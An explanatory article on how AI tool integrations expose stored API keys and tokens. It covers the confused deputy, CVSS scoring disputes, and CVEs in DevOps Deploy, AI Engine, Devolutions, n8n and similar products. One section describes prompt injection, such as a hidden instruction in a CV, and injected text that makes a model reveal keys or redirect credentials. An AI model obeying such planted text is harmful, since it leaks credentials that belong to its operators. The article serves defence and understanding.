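# Privilege escalation and credential theft through AI tool integrations

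## How AI products come to hold passwords and keys

The AI products that companies buy, such as chat assistants and tools that run automated tasks, rely on other systems for most of what they do. They send text to a language model that usually runs on another firm's servers, look up records in databases, and read or write in email, file storage and other business applications. Each of these configured connections is called an integration. The other system must verify who is calling, so the product presents a credential (a password, key, token or certificate). An AI product with many integrations accumulates credentials for many systems, and anyone who can change its settings may be able to obtain those credentials.

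Storing passwords and keys in an AI product can allow privilege escalation, which means gaining rights that an account should not have, in the same system or a connected one. For example, someone with full rights over an AI assistant but none over the payroll database may be able to get the database's password from the assistant.

Integrations used to need custom code for every pair of products. In 2024 Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* offered a common format, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which is an open standard for connecting AI applications to external tools and data. A company puts its data behind an MCP server, and an AI application with an MCP client can connect to it. In July 2026 MCP's maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Downloads are a poor guide to the number of companies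 using it, since automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly. The maintainers also reported that developers spend most of their integration time on authorization, which means deciding who may do what. One reason may be that a single deployment can join systems that belong to different organisations, as Tabata (2026) explains in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*.

### Three credentials for one assistant

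Harrow Freight, an invented company, has bought an AI assistant for its staff. Joan, in the IT department, is the assistant's administrator, a user who can change a product's settings or other users' rights. The scope of that role varies by product, and Joan's covers only the assistant.

She first needs an API key for the model provider. An API (application programming interface) is the part of a service that other programs call, and the key is a long random string that the provider issues to a customer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) classes such keys as bearer secrets, which means that anyone who has one can use it. The provider cannot distinguish Harrow's assistant from a thief's laptop if both send the same key. A key also tends to give access to a whole account, and it usually works until someone cancels it.

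Joan uses an OAuth token for the company's shared drive. This is a credential that lets one application act in another within granted limits, without the user's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard that defines the scheme, lists the problems with giving passwords to other applications. The applications had to store the passwords, typically in readable form, and got far more access than they needed. A user could not cut off one application without changing the password for all of them. Under OAuth, the user logs in at a server that the drive trusts and approves the request, and that server issues the application an access token with a set scope and lifetime. It may also issue a refresh token, which the application uses to get new access tokens when the old ones expire. Anyone who holds an ordinary access token can use it, though some variants also require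 the caller to prove control of a separate key.

The assistant also compiles a shipping summary at night, when no employee is logged in. It does this through a service identity, an account that belongs to software. Microsoft calls such an account a service principal, and Google calls it a service account or service agent. Hardt's standard also allows an application to present its own credentials and act on its own behalf. The account has its own rights, which may be broader than those of any employee who talks to the assistant.

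### From the settings page to the outgoing request

Joan copies the API key from the provider's website and pastes it into the assistant's settings page, next to the address of the provider's service. Her browser sends both to the assistant's server over an encrypted connection. The server receives the key as readable text, encrypts it, and stores the encrypted key in a database. After that, the settings page shows a row of dots in place of the key.

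Companies use n8n, for example, to chain AI models and business applications into automated workflows. According to n8n's *Set a custom encryption key*, the software generates a random encryption key at first launch, saves it in a folder on the server and uses it to encrypt credentials before storing them in the database. n8n's *Rotate encryption keys* describes a newer design with two layers. A credential key encrypts the credentials and is stored in the same database, encrypted under a master key that the operator sets during installation. The operator can then replace the credential key without changing the master key.

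When an employee at Harrow asks the assistant which deliveries are late, the server fetches the encrypted API key from the database, decrypts it in memory, and attaches it to a request, typically in a header, which is a labelled line sent before the content. The server sends the request to the address in the settings. The provider checks the key, runs the model and bills Harrow. There are hundreds of these requests a day, some in the middle of the night, so nobody can be expected to type a password for each one. The server must therefore be able to decrypt the key unattended at any time.

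### What encryption in storage stops

Copes reduces the subject to two questions in *Threat-model encrypted data*, a lesson for software developers: who has the key, and whom is the encryption meant to keep out? Encryption in storage protects the data from someone who steals a disk, a backup or a copy of the database. In *Encryption at rest*, a white paper from the security firm NCC Group, Pettitt (2017) contrasts that thief with an attacker who can query the running system, which decrypts the data for the attacker as it does for everyone else.

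Pettitt illustrates the danger with OneLogin, which logs employees of other firms into their cloud applications and so has to keep credentials in a form that software can decrypt without a human. In 2017 an attacker obtained keys to OneLogin's own cloud account and gathered data for seven hours before staff noticed. The encrypted credentials and their decryption keys were both in the environment the attacker had entered, and OneLogin could not rule out that the attacker had read the credentials.

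The same logic explains n8n's advice to customers whose master key has leaked. Changing the key isn't enough, because anyone with the old key and an old copy of the database can still decrypt everything in it. The customer also has to replace each stored credential at the service that issued it. Some products don't even encrypt the credentials they store. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, finds that many frameworks for building AI agents steer developers towards keeping API keys in unencrypted environment variables, which are settings a program reads when it starts.

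An insider may not need the encryption key to read encrypted data. Willison's *Encryption At Rest* relays an example from the security engineer Scott Arciszewski, in which Bob can write to a database but cannot decrypt it. Bob copies Alice's encrypted record over his own and logs in to the application as himself, and the application decrypts Alice's data and shows it to him. The application checked that Bob was entitled to his record but not whose data it contained. Developers can prevent this by binding each value to its owner when they encrypt it, so that a copy stored elsewhere fails to decrypt. Montana State University's *Insecure Cryptographic Storage* describes a related fault, in which a database decrypted card numbers automatically for any query, including an attacker's. It recommends letting only the back-end applications decrypt the numbers, not the public-facing web application.

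### Using a key without seeing it

Many products offer use-only access, which lets a person use a credential through the product without seeing its value. In n8n, a credential's creator can share it with colleagues, who get the "Can use" role. According to n8n's *Share credentials securely*, they can run workflows with the credential but cannot see or edit its details.

According to the same documentation, the owners and administrators of an n8n installation can view and share every credential on it, although within team projects they can use a member's credential only after the member shares it. In a post on the company's forum, *Owners and Admins can get access to sensitive user data*, a customer setting up an earlier version objected that if an employee connected his Google Drive, the installation's owners could use that connection to get into the drive. n8n's *End-user credentials* describes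 an alternative, still a preview feature, in which each employee connects an account that only he or she can see and use. By default, everyone who runs a workflow still uses the same fixed credential.

Joan should not have all the access that her product has. Securosis (2009), a security research firm, made this argument about database administrators, who can perform almost any function in a database but have no legitimate need to look at most of the data. Suppose Harrow's finance team gives the assistant a password to the invoice database so that it can look up invoices. Joan's job is to keep the assistant running, and nobody decided that she may read the invoices, let alone alter them. With the password, she could log in to the database directly and use every right it carries, and the database's logs would record the assistant's account instead of hers. At a firm of ten people, Joan may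 also run the database, in which case the password gives her no new access.

The finance team's position follows the principle of least privilege. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They valued the principle mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when someone has misused a privilege. For Harrow, it means a database password that only allows reading invoices and an administrator's role that covers only the assistant.

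Joan may still be able to get the finance team's password even though it is hidden behind dots. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate the difficulty with a user named O'Hara. To find out whether there is any way he could access file X, one must check whether he has access now, whether he can change the rules for the file, whether he can change who may change the rules, and so on. Joan cannot read the password, but she can change the settings that govern what the assistant does with it.

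### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy, an operating-system designer, described the underlying fault in 1988. His paper *The Confused Deputy* tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that turns programmers' code into something a computer can run. The compiler kept statistics on its own use in a file in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. The directory also held the company's billing records.

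Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The customer had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write there, found that it did, and let it overwrite the billing records. Security engineers have since used the term "confused deputy" for any program that someone gets to do something the program is authorized to do but he is not.

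Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found none adequate. The compiler could not refuse every file outside the customer's directory, since customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse the billing file by name, but the directory containing it held other sensitive files and would hold more. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong, without being changed, when somebody gave the compiler the extra permission. Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and had no way to specify which one a given write relied on.

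He preferred to solve this with capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that each identify an object and grant access to it. A customer would give the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of its name. The customer would have no ticket for the billing file, so he could not direct the compiler to it. Tymshare first tried a more modest fix, a system call that let the compiler declare which of two authorities it was using, but soon found that some applications needed more than two authorities.

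Harrow's assistant is in the same position as the compiler. It gets its settings from Joan and its database password from the finance team. Unless its designers restricted the password to the purpose for which finance supplied it, Joan's settings determine where the password goes.

A language model makes the problem worse because it can follow instructions in any text that reaches it. Prompt injection means placing text in a model's input to make the model follow an attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in his CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring model to approve him. In SQL injection, a database executes an intruder's text as a command, and programmers can prevent this by passing commands and data separately. A language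 model has no such separation to enforce, because it predicts the next piece of text from everything before it. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" and expects no complete cure. He recommends using ordinary code to limit what a model's output can trigger. He also likes a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have only a party's privileges while it processes that party's text.

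Harrow's API key never enters the model's input, because the server attaches it to the request separately. But when an employee pastes a key into the chat, the model receives it. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) traces the resulting copies in the conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages. An attacker can then inject text that tells the model to reveal the key, which is the argument for a credential broker, a component that adds the credential to an approved request so that the model never receives it.

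### Who the attacker is, and the routes to a credential

Saltzer and Schroeder thought the biggest complication in a shared system was that the intruder may be one of its legitimate users. At Harrow, that could be Joan, the rightful administrator, if she exceeds her authority. Her login is genuine, so stronger login checks would not stop her. The only safeguards are limits on her role and logs she cannot edit. An outsider who has taken over Joan's account, perhaps with a stolen password, has the same rights inside the product, but a better login check might have kept him out. An ordinary employee could also become an administrator through a software flaw that the vendor can fix, such as a missing check on who may change a user's role.

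Whether a flaw requires administrator access affects how seriously companies take it. Vendors and researchers list software vulnerabilities under public CVE numbers and commonly rate their severity from 0 to 10 on the CVSS scale, which gives a lower score, other things being equal, to a flaw that only an administrator can exploit. The lower score is fair for the flaw in isolation, because fewer people can exploit it, but it is misleading when another flaw in the same product lets any employee gain administrator access.

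Four routes lead from an administrator's rights to another system's authority:

- **Read-back:** the product returns or displays a saved credential, sometimes in the data behind a page that shows only dots.
- **Redirection:** the attacker changes the address to which the product sends a credential, and receives it there.
- **Taking over a service identity:** the attacker gains control of an account that belongs to software and acts with its rights.
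- **Theft of a token:** the attacker copies an OAuth token and presents it to the application that accepts it, with no need for the user's password.

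## IBM and HCL DevOps Deploy: recovering a saved model key

Companies use IBM DevOps Deploy to install new versions of their own software on their servers. Langehennig (2025) describes the product's first AI feature in *Introducing IBM DevOps Deploy 8.1.2 which includes a new AI assistant*. When an installation fails, a user can press a button called the Deployment Genie beside the failed step. The product sends that step's log to an AI service that the company has configured, and displays the service's diagnosis. If the service requires an API key, the product has to store it.

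In December 2025 IBM disclosed that a user with permission to configure the language-model integration in DevOps Deploy could recover an API token saved earlier, according to NIST's *CVE-2025-14148 Detail* (2025). HCLSoftware sells a product with the same name and version numbers. On 7 January 2026 it disclosed what looks like the same flaw under a separate number, CVE-2025-62327. Its description, in MITRE's *HCL DevOps Deploy is susceptible to insufficiently protected credentials* (2026), differs from IBM's only slightly in wording.

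The role covers only the AI connection, and neither description lists administrator access to the whole product as a requirement. Both vendors filed the flaw under "insufficiently protected credentials", a broad category that includes insecure storage and transmission. Neither description explains how a user could recover the key, so outsiders cannot tell which check was missing, or whether the product displayed the key or sent it somewhere the user chose.

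### Affected and fixed versions

IBM lists versions 8.1 through 8.1.2.3 as affected. That range appears to start too early, because the Deployment Genie, which Langehennig calls the product's first AI integration, was only added in 8.1.2. A single HCL record gives the first affected version as 8.1.2.0 in the description and 8.1 in the field for affected versions.

HCL lists version 8.1.2.3 as affected, but INCIBE's *CVE-2025-62327* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, excludes it. This difference at the end of the range matters more to a customer, because a company that relied on INCIBE's list could stay on 8.1.2.3 and believe it was safe.

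The first fixed release is very probably 8.1.2.4 in both products. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-14148* (2025) ends IBM's affected range at that version, and Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-1838* (2026) advises HCL's customers to upgrade to a version newer than 8.1.2.3. Another flaw in the same versions, which left web traffic unencrypted, provides indirect evidence. IBM (2025) told customers to fix that flaw by upgrading to 8.1.2.4, or to 8.2.0.0 or later, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-62330* (2025) ends HCL's affected range just before 8.1.2.4. Upgrading does not cancel a key that someone has already copied, so a careful customer would also replace the key at the model provider.

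### How one input separates 6.5 from 4.9

OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-14148* (2025) shows that IBM rated its flaw 6.5 out of 10. HCL rated its own flaw 4.9. Both used version 3.1 of CVSS, a scoring system maintained by FIRST, an international association of security teams. CVSS uses a formula to calculate a base score from eight inputs that an assessor chooses to describe the flaw. The two vendors chose the same values for seven of the eight.

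| Input | IBM | HCL | Number in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's position | anywhere on the network | anywhere on the network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity | low | low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | **low** | **high** | 0.62 for low, 0.27 for high |
| Action by another user | none | none | 0.85 |
| Scope (whether harm crosses into another system) | unchanged | unchanged | selects the version of the formula |
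| Loss of confidentiality | high | high | 0.56 |
| Loss of integrity | none | none | 0 |
| Loss of availability | none | none | 0 |

The formula adds a figure for impact to a figure for exploitability. Impact depends on the last three rows:

6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0)] = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595

Exploitability depends on the first four:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × privileges = 4.573 × privileges

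With IBM's value for privileges, exploitability is 4.573 × 0.62 = 2.835, and the total is 6.430. With HCL's value, exploitability is 4.573 × 0.27 = 1.235, and the total is 4.830. CVSS rounds up to the next tenth, which gives 6.5 and 4.9. The 1.6-point gap comes entirely from the vendors' different views of how much access the attacker needs beforehand.

Imprecision in the formula is too small to explain a gap of that size. In *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) tested the formula by asking twelve experts from the group that maintains CVSS to compare 66 combinations of inputs, which together describe 90% of the vulnerabilities in the US national database. They then found the scores closest to the formula's that fitted the experts' combined judgments. These differed from the formula's scores by 0.13 points on average and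 0.40 at most.

HCL's "high" rating for privileges required fits CVSS 3.1 better than IBM's "low". The standard uses "low" for an ordinary user who can normally affect only their own files and settings, and "high" for someone with significant control over settings that apply to the whole product. The right to configure the AI connection counts as "high" because the connection serves everyone who presses the button. IBM may have chosen "low" because a person with this one permission controls little else in the product.

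Both scores fall in CVSS's medium range, 4.0 to 6.9. A company that prioritizes repairs by label will treat the two flaws alike, but one that uses a cutoff of, say, 6.0 for urgent repairs will fix IBM's product before HCL's.

### Whether an administrator's access counts as a vulnerability

A sceptic could object that neither score should exist. The company trusts this user to set up the AI connection, and he may well have typed in the key himself. At a small firm, he can probably also log in to the model provider's website, where he could quickly create another key. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, entered "none" under exploitation for both flaws. Exploit Intel lists a 0.25% chance that attackers will use IBM's flaw in the next thirty days, as estimated by the statistical model EPSS.

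The evidence about attacks is weaker than it looks, because CISA made its entry for HCL's flaw eight minutes after HCL published the record, before anyone had time to report an attack. DevOps Deploy also wouldn't log a thief's use of the key, which would happen at the model provider. The customer might notice an unusual bill without connecting it to a flaw in its deployment software.

The argument about trust is better. FIRST's *User Guide* for CVSS version 3.1 tells assessors to count only the access an attack adds. If the user was already entitled to know the key, recovering it gives him nothing new, so the loss of confidentiality is "none" and the score is zero. But both vendors rated the loss "high". They disagreed about how privileged the user was, but both treated the key as something he was not supposed to have.

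I.T. departments have practical reasons to see it that way. Someone with use-only access can use the key in DevOps Deploy for one kind of request, the analysis of a failed step, while someone who possesses the key can send the provider any request it allows, at the company's expense. The key is a credential for the provider's system, and permission to configure a deployment tool does not imply permission to use that system freely.

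An assessor who accepted this point could also mark the scope as "changed", which CVSS allows when a flaw in one system harms a system under someone else's control. That would raise HCL's score from 4.9 to 6.8 and IBM's from 6.5 to 7.7. The choice is debatable because the misuse at the provider is a separate step after the theft.

Staff can also take the key with them when they leave. Suppose Joan, who administers Harrow Freight's assistant, copies the model key and then takes a job elsewhere. Harrow closes her account on her last day, but the key still works until someone cancels it at the provider. Harrow would need to know that she had it, but masking the key with dots on the settings page encourages everyone to assume that she did not.

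If the bill then doubles, Harrow will struggle to find out why, because the key identifies only the company. Network addresses in the provider's logs might narrow the search. When Joan works through the assistant, however, the assistant's logs can record her name.

The flaw is close to harmless at a firm where one person runs both the deployment tool and the provider account. In a larger company, different people usually do the two jobs, and HCL's rating of 4.9 seems fair there because the flaw is real but much less serious than one that any employee could exploit.

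That rating assumes that only the person the company chose as administrator uses the account. An outsider who takes over the account for an hour can copy the key, and resetting the account's password will not revoke it.

### AI Engine: becoming an administrator

AI Engine, a WordPress plugin, has had flaws that gave outsiders and ordinary users administrator rights. It has more than 100,000 active installations, according to Wordfence's *100,000 WordPress Sites Affected by Privilege Escalation Vulnerability in AI Engine* (2025). Through MCP, the plugin lets an AI application such as ChatGPT or Claude manage a website, including its user accounts. The application identifies itself with a token, which is normally sent separately from the web address it calls.

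The plugin also had an option, off by default, that put the token in the address. WordPress publishes an index of the addresses at which other programs can call a site. AI Engine's developer had not marked the addresses containing the token as hidden, so WordPress listed them in this index, where any visitor could read the token. A visitor with the token could use MCP to create an administrator account or promote an account he already had. This flaw, CVE-2025-11749, scored 9.8, partly because the attacker needed no account.

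The researcher Emiliano Versini reported the flaw to Wordfence, a WordPress security firm, on 4 October 2025, a day after the faulty code appeared. Wordfence confirmed the report and told the developer, Jordy Meow, on 14 October, and he released version 3.1.4 five days later. The new version keeps the addresses out of the index, but it cannot make a published token secret again, so Wordfence told site owners who had used the option to also replace the token. The UAE Cyber Security Council advised them to switch the option off unless strictly needed and to check for unauthorized administrator accounts.

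About a year after the patch, Wordfence's *AI Engine <= 3.1.3* (2025) still showed two blocked attacks in the previous 24 hours. That is a small number for such a common plugin, perhaps because few sites had turned the option on.

In May 2026, another flaw opened a similar path for existing account holders. According to Wordfence's *AI Engine 3.4.9* (2026), version 3.4.9 accepted any valid OAuth token for MCP access without checking that its owner was an administrator. A subscriber, the lowest of WordPress's standard roles, could therefore become an administrator. The remedy is to check what callers are allowed to do as well as who they are.

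After either attack, the new administrator could presumably read the site's saved keys, since AI Engine made them available to administrators. Requiring "high" privileges would have given these sites little protection.

### Read-back: secrets behind the settings page

A third flaw in AI Engine, CVE-2026-16954, is a clear case of read-back and did not require the administrator's role. WPScan's *AI Engine < 3.6.4* (2026) credits Revanth Hari Narayana Matte with the discovery.

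A server usually sends the current settings with a settings page so that the page can fill in its form. AI Engine included the site's third-party API key and authentication tokens in this data, in readable form, and editors could open one of the pages that carried it. WordPress editors manage a site's articles but do not normally control its plugins or settings. NIST's *CVE-2026-16954 Detail* (2026) notes that the plugin reserved these secrets for administrators everywhere else.

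The server should have removed the secrets before sending the data. Covering them with dots in the browser would not have helped, because the editor's computer would already have received them. Version 3.6.4 fixed the flaw in July 2026. A more general remedy is a write-only field, where the server accepts a new key but never returns the old one, even to an administrator.

Assessors disagreed about this flaw even more than about DevOps Deploy. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-16954* lists a score of 6.5, with the same inputs that IBM used. Wordfence gave it 2.7, which the formula produces when the required privileges are high and the loss of confidentiality is low. The higher score is more convincing, because an editor has fewer privileges than an administrator, and losing a working API key hardly seems minor when whoever holds it can run up charges on the owner's account.

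One WordPress installation can host a network of sites, each with its own administrator, under a network administrator who controls them all. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-75796* (2026) describes a flaw in the AI Engine plugin that let the administrator of one site take over any account on the network, including the network administrator's. The plugin did not check whether that administrator had authority over the account being changed. Version 3.6.1 fixed this. Although only administrators could exploit the flaw, INCIBE lists a score of 7.2, while Wordfence gave it 4.7.

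INCIBE's *CVE-2026-16955* (2026) describes a related flaw in AI Engine, which did not restrict which server files a user could have it read and forward to an external service. Before version 3.6.6 fixed this, the administrator of a single site could obtain configuration and secrets belonging to the whole network. In both cases, the network's owner had trusted the administrator with only one site.

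Products can also leak secrets through their logs. DevOps Deploy masks secret values when it displays other settings that contain them, but IBM disclosed in 2026 that the masking could fail if a secret began with certain characters outside the basic English set. IBM warned in a separate bulletin that some plug-ins' logs could expose sensitive values to anyone able to read them. The Deployment Genie makes such a leak more serious because it sends the log of a failed step to an outside AI service, presumably including any password in the log.

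### The same exposure in Devolutions' products

Devolutions makes software that I.T. departments use to store passwords and connect to remote machines. On 28 November 2025 it disclosed that two of its products, Remote Desktop Manager and Devolutions Server, could show the API keys for their AI integrations to some logged-in users who weren't authorized to see them. Devolutions' *DEVO-2025-0017* (2025) describes the harm as limited to misuse of the AI service, such as unauthorized charges. The keys gave no additional rights in Devolutions' products and no access to other sensitive data there.

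Devolutions rated the flaw 7.1, or high, under CVSS 4.0. That version uses a different formula from the one behind IBM's score, so the number does not show that this exposure was worse than IBM's. IBM and HCL described a user with permission to configure the integration, whereas Devolutions described users who were not authorized to see the keys at all. The sceptic's argument about trusted administrators therefore does not apply to the users Devolutions described.

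Remote Desktop Manager is fixed in version 2025.3.25.0 and later. For Devolutions Server, the advisory lists version 2025.3.10.0 as both affected and fixed. The CVE record (CVE-2025-13683), reproduced in Tenable's *Devolutions Server < 2025.3.10.0 AI Integration API Key Exposure*, ends the affected range at 2025.3.8.0, so 2025.3.10.0 is most likely the fixed version. In February 2026, Tenable knew of no exploit.

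## n8n: sending a shared credential to the wrong server

Devolutions' products displayed keys to users who should not have seen them. A product can also leak a key without displaying it, through redirection, where a user chooses which server receives the key. n8n has a setting that should prevent this, but between February and September 2026 at least seven published flaws let users get around it.

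An n8n workflow is a chain of steps called nodes. Most nodes work with one service, such as a particular email system or model provider. The HTTP Request node is more general. The user enters a web address, and n8n sends a request there with whichever credential the user has picked.

According to n8n, an employee with use-only access can add the credential to his own workflows. He therefore has some control over where it is sent. If someone shares a workflow but keeps its credentials private, the recipient can run the workflow but can't edit the nodes that use those credentials. That protection no longer applies once the owner shares the credential itself.

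### From a typed address to a stolen key

Suppose Harrow Freight uses n8n, and the finance team has given Tom, a dispatcher, use-only access to its key for a model provider. Tom adds a language-model node to a workflow, picks the finance team's key from a menu and types an address into the field for the provider's server. When the workflow runs, n8n sends a request containing the key to that address.

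If the address belongs to a server that Tom rents, his server receives the key in readable form. An encrypted connection does not protect the key from Tom, because the encryption ends at the server he chose. He can then use the key outside n8n.

n8n is a confused deputy here. Tom may choose an address and n8n may use the key, but n8n has to check whether this particular key may go to this particular address.

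Removing the address field would solve the problem, but the field lets one node connect to different services. Many model providers accept requests in OpenAI's format, as does much of the software for running models on a company's own machines. The field also makes language-model nodes more exposed to redirection than a node that always contacts the same service.

### The list of allowed domains

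n8n's safeguard is a field called "Allowed HTTP Request Domains", which appears on many of its credentials. According to n8n's *Create and edit credentials*, the field can allow every domain, allow only the domains on a list, or bar the credential from the HTTP Request node altogether. If the finance team lists only the provider's domain, n8n should refuse to send the key to Tom's server.

The list protects a key only if every domain on it is safe. A sample list in n8n's documentation includes a public testing service that can reply with a copy of the request it receives. A user could have n8n send a key there and read it in the reply. Owners should list only the service that issued the key.

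The same documentation states that the field has no effect in a credential's own dedicated node. That is reasonable if the node has a fixed address, since the key can only go to the provider, but not if the node has an address field that could direct the key to another server.

n8n's later fixes suggest that the missing check was a flaw, even though it could be read as a documented limitation. n8n added the check to several dedicated nodes and treated its absence as a vulnerability, but seems not to have updated the documentation.

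### Seven ways around the limit

An attacker could exploit any of the seven flaws without administrator rights, but needed an account that could use the credential and, in most cases, build or edit workflows.

| Disclosed in 2026 | CVE number | Where the limit failed | Fixed versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 February | CVE-2026-25631 | HTTP Request node, when the list used wildcards | 1.121.0 |
| 19 May | CVE-2026-56348 | Helper function for node settings | 2.20.0 |
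| 9 July | CVE-2026-59207 | MCP connector for AI agents | 2.27.4 and 2.28.1 |
| 22 July | CVE-2026-72771 | Several AI and language-model nodes | 2.31.5 and 2.32.1 |
| 22 July | CVE-2026-65596 | GraphQL node | 1.123.64, 2.29.8 and 2.30.1 |
| 20 August | CVE-2026-77081 | GraphQL node, second credential | 1.123.69, 2.33.4 and 2.34.1 |
| 8 September | CVE-2026-86082 | Model search in the OpenAI Chat Model node | 1.123.76, 2.37.7 and 2.38.2 |

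The February flaw was in the HTTP Request node, the only place where the documentation mentioned a check. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25631* (2026), an entry in the software company's vulnerability database, describes how a logged-in user could send a credential to a domain its owner had not intended. The flaw only mattered if the owner's list of allowed domains contained a wildcard such as `*.example.com`, which covers every address under example.com.

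GitLab does not explain how the comparison failed. A common mistake when matching a wildcard such as *.example.com is to check only that the address ends in "example.com" and forget the dot before it, which also lets through a stranger's domain such as notexample.com. Corgea's *n8n's domain allowlist bypass enables credential exfiltration* relays a workaround for customers who could not upgrade at once, which was to replace the wildcards with explicit domains.

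The May flaw was in a helper function that n8n uses while a user sets up a node. The function used the credential to fetch menu choices from the outside service, but it did not apply the limit. According to GitLab's *GHSA-3875-8gcx-7v46* (2026), any logged-in user with access to the credential could exploit the flaw.

CISA recorded no exploitation of this flaw, according to the public record reproduced in CIRCL's *CVE-2026-56348* (2026). A customer could have trouble confirming that its own installation was not attacked. Filling a menu does not run a workflow, so an attack may have left nothing in the workflow history.

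In July the gap was in n8n's AI Agents feature, which lets a language model call outside tools. When a user connected a tool through MCP by entering its address, n8n did not check that address against the credential's list of allowed domains. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59207* (2026) describes the attacker as a member-level user with use-only access, which at Harrow would be someone like Tom. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-59207* (2026), the attack was possible only if the operator had switched on the AI Agents module and someone had shared a domain-restricted credential with a member.

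The flaw closest to Tom's case came two weeks later. GitLab's *GHSA-64xh-79j6-r5v8* (2026) reports that several AI and language-model nodes ignored a credential's domain restriction whenever a user filled in the address field. A workflow editor with use-only access to the credential could send the key to his own server. This was possible only on installations where an owner had shared a domain-restricted credential.

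The flaw received its CVE number in August. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72771* (2026) lists every version before 2.32.1 as affected, although GitLab counts 2.31.5 as fixed. A scanner that relies on the CVE record may therefore wrongly flag 2.31.5.

GitLab counts an installation as affected by the July flaws only if it had restricted a credential's domains, which could wrongly reassure customers who had set no restrictions. Their installations were no safer, because anyone who could use a credential could already send it to any address. The advisories exclude these customers because n8n was working as they had configured it.

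The severity scores don't help much in comparing the flaws. Each of the first four let a user who could already use a credential obtain its value, yet GitLab lists their CVSS 3.1 scores as 5.0, 9.1, 8.5 and 7.7. The February score is lowest because the assessor rated the loss of confidentiality as low, which is hard to defend if the attacker gets a working key. The helper function scores 9.1, above the 7.7 for the AI nodes, only because the assessor also counted small losses of integrity and availability. Under CVSS 4.0, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-56348* (2026) gives the helper function 5.3, which is medium instead of critical.

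### Why the fault kept returning

n8n enforced the domain limit separately in different components. A developer who wrote a new node had to include the check, and if he forgot, the node still worked. It sent the key to the right provider for honest users, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the omission.

The GraphQL node shows how hard it is to fix such a design one component at a time. GraphQL is a language for requesting data from a service, and the node sends its queries to an address that the user supplies. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65596* (2026) reports that the node did not enforce the allowed-domains limit for several common types of credential, although the HTTP Request node did. n8n fixed that, but in August Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-77081* (2026) described a way to attach two credentials of different types to the same node. The node checked the allowed domains for only the first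 credential but sent both.

The September flaw repeated the one from May in a different place. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-86082* (2026) explains that the OpenAI Chat Model node by then checked the address on normal calls to the model, but not when it filled the menu of available models. GCVE's *368 vulnerabilities by n8n*, a collection of public records, traces the flaw to menu code that did not call the existing function for this check.

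Customers had to keep upgrading until version 2.37.7 or 2.38.2 to get all seven fixes. Staying on the older 1.x series was riskier because GitLab lists no 1.x version that fixes the helper function or the AI nodes, although n8n was still releasing fixes for that series in September.

Other rules in n8n had similar gaps. A workflow's owner can restrict which other workflows may call it. n8n enforced this restriction in the node that normally makes such calls, but a flaw listed in GCVE's collection meant that it did not apply when someone gave the workflow to an AI agent as a tool. The agent's builder could then run the workflow and read the data it returned.

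n8n can stream its logs to an outside server and attach a credential so that the server accepts them. It did not check whether the user setting this up had any right to the credential he selected. A user with limited administrative rights, through a custom role that covered log streaming, could therefore select a credential belonging to another project and send it to a server he controlled.

An outsider could also redirect a credential through n8n's built-in AI assistant, which can help a user set up a credential and sends a test request to see whether it works. The assistant accepted a test address without checking that it belonged to the right service. If the user brought text from an attacker's web page into the conversation, that text could influence the address. Versions 2.37.7 and 2.38.2 fixed this flaw and the ones in log streaming and agent tools.

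### The same fault in other products

LobeChat, a chat application that companies can run on their own servers, had a redirection flaw in 2024. According to Vulners, a vulnerability database, a logged-in user could change the provider's address in the browser and receive the server's real API key. Versions before 0.162.25 were vulnerable.

Crawl4AI, which collects web pages for use by language models, disclosed a flaw of this kind in June 2026. Its server sent the operator's key to whatever address the caller put in the request, and by default it did not require callers to log in. According to Corgea's *Crawl4AI*, the fixed server ignores addresses supplied by callers and works out the correct one from the provider's name.

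Callers could also choose which of the Crawl4AI server's secrets it sent as the key, including the secret it used to sign login tokens. The maintainers blocked secrets whose names match certain patterns. That is weaker than fixing the address, because a new secret's name may not match any of the patterns.

LiteLLM, a gateway that holds keys for many model providers, also had a redirection flaw, so the problem is not limited to n8n's workflow editor. Each of these products let a user or caller choose the address to which someone else's key would be sent.

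Flyto2 Core, a Python package that can call language models, checked the address but could still leak the operator's provider key. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-67425* (2026), the package took the key from the server's settings and sent it to an address the caller controlled. A filter blocked internal addresses but allowed any public address, which an attacker's server normally has. Version 2.26.7 fixed the flaw.

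The filter blocked internal addresses to prevent server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an outsider uses a company's server to reach machines that he cannot reach himself. It did not stop the server from sending a credential to an external address.

### One check where requests leave

n8n has had a shared check on outgoing requests since version 2.12.0, before most of its domain-limit flaws came to light. According to n8n's *SSRF protection*, an operator who enables it can have n8n compare requests from user-controlled nodes with blocked and allowed address ranges. The check also covers redirects, where a server answers by sending the caller on to another address. But it works by address range and takes no account of which credential a request carries. Tom's rented server would normally pass.

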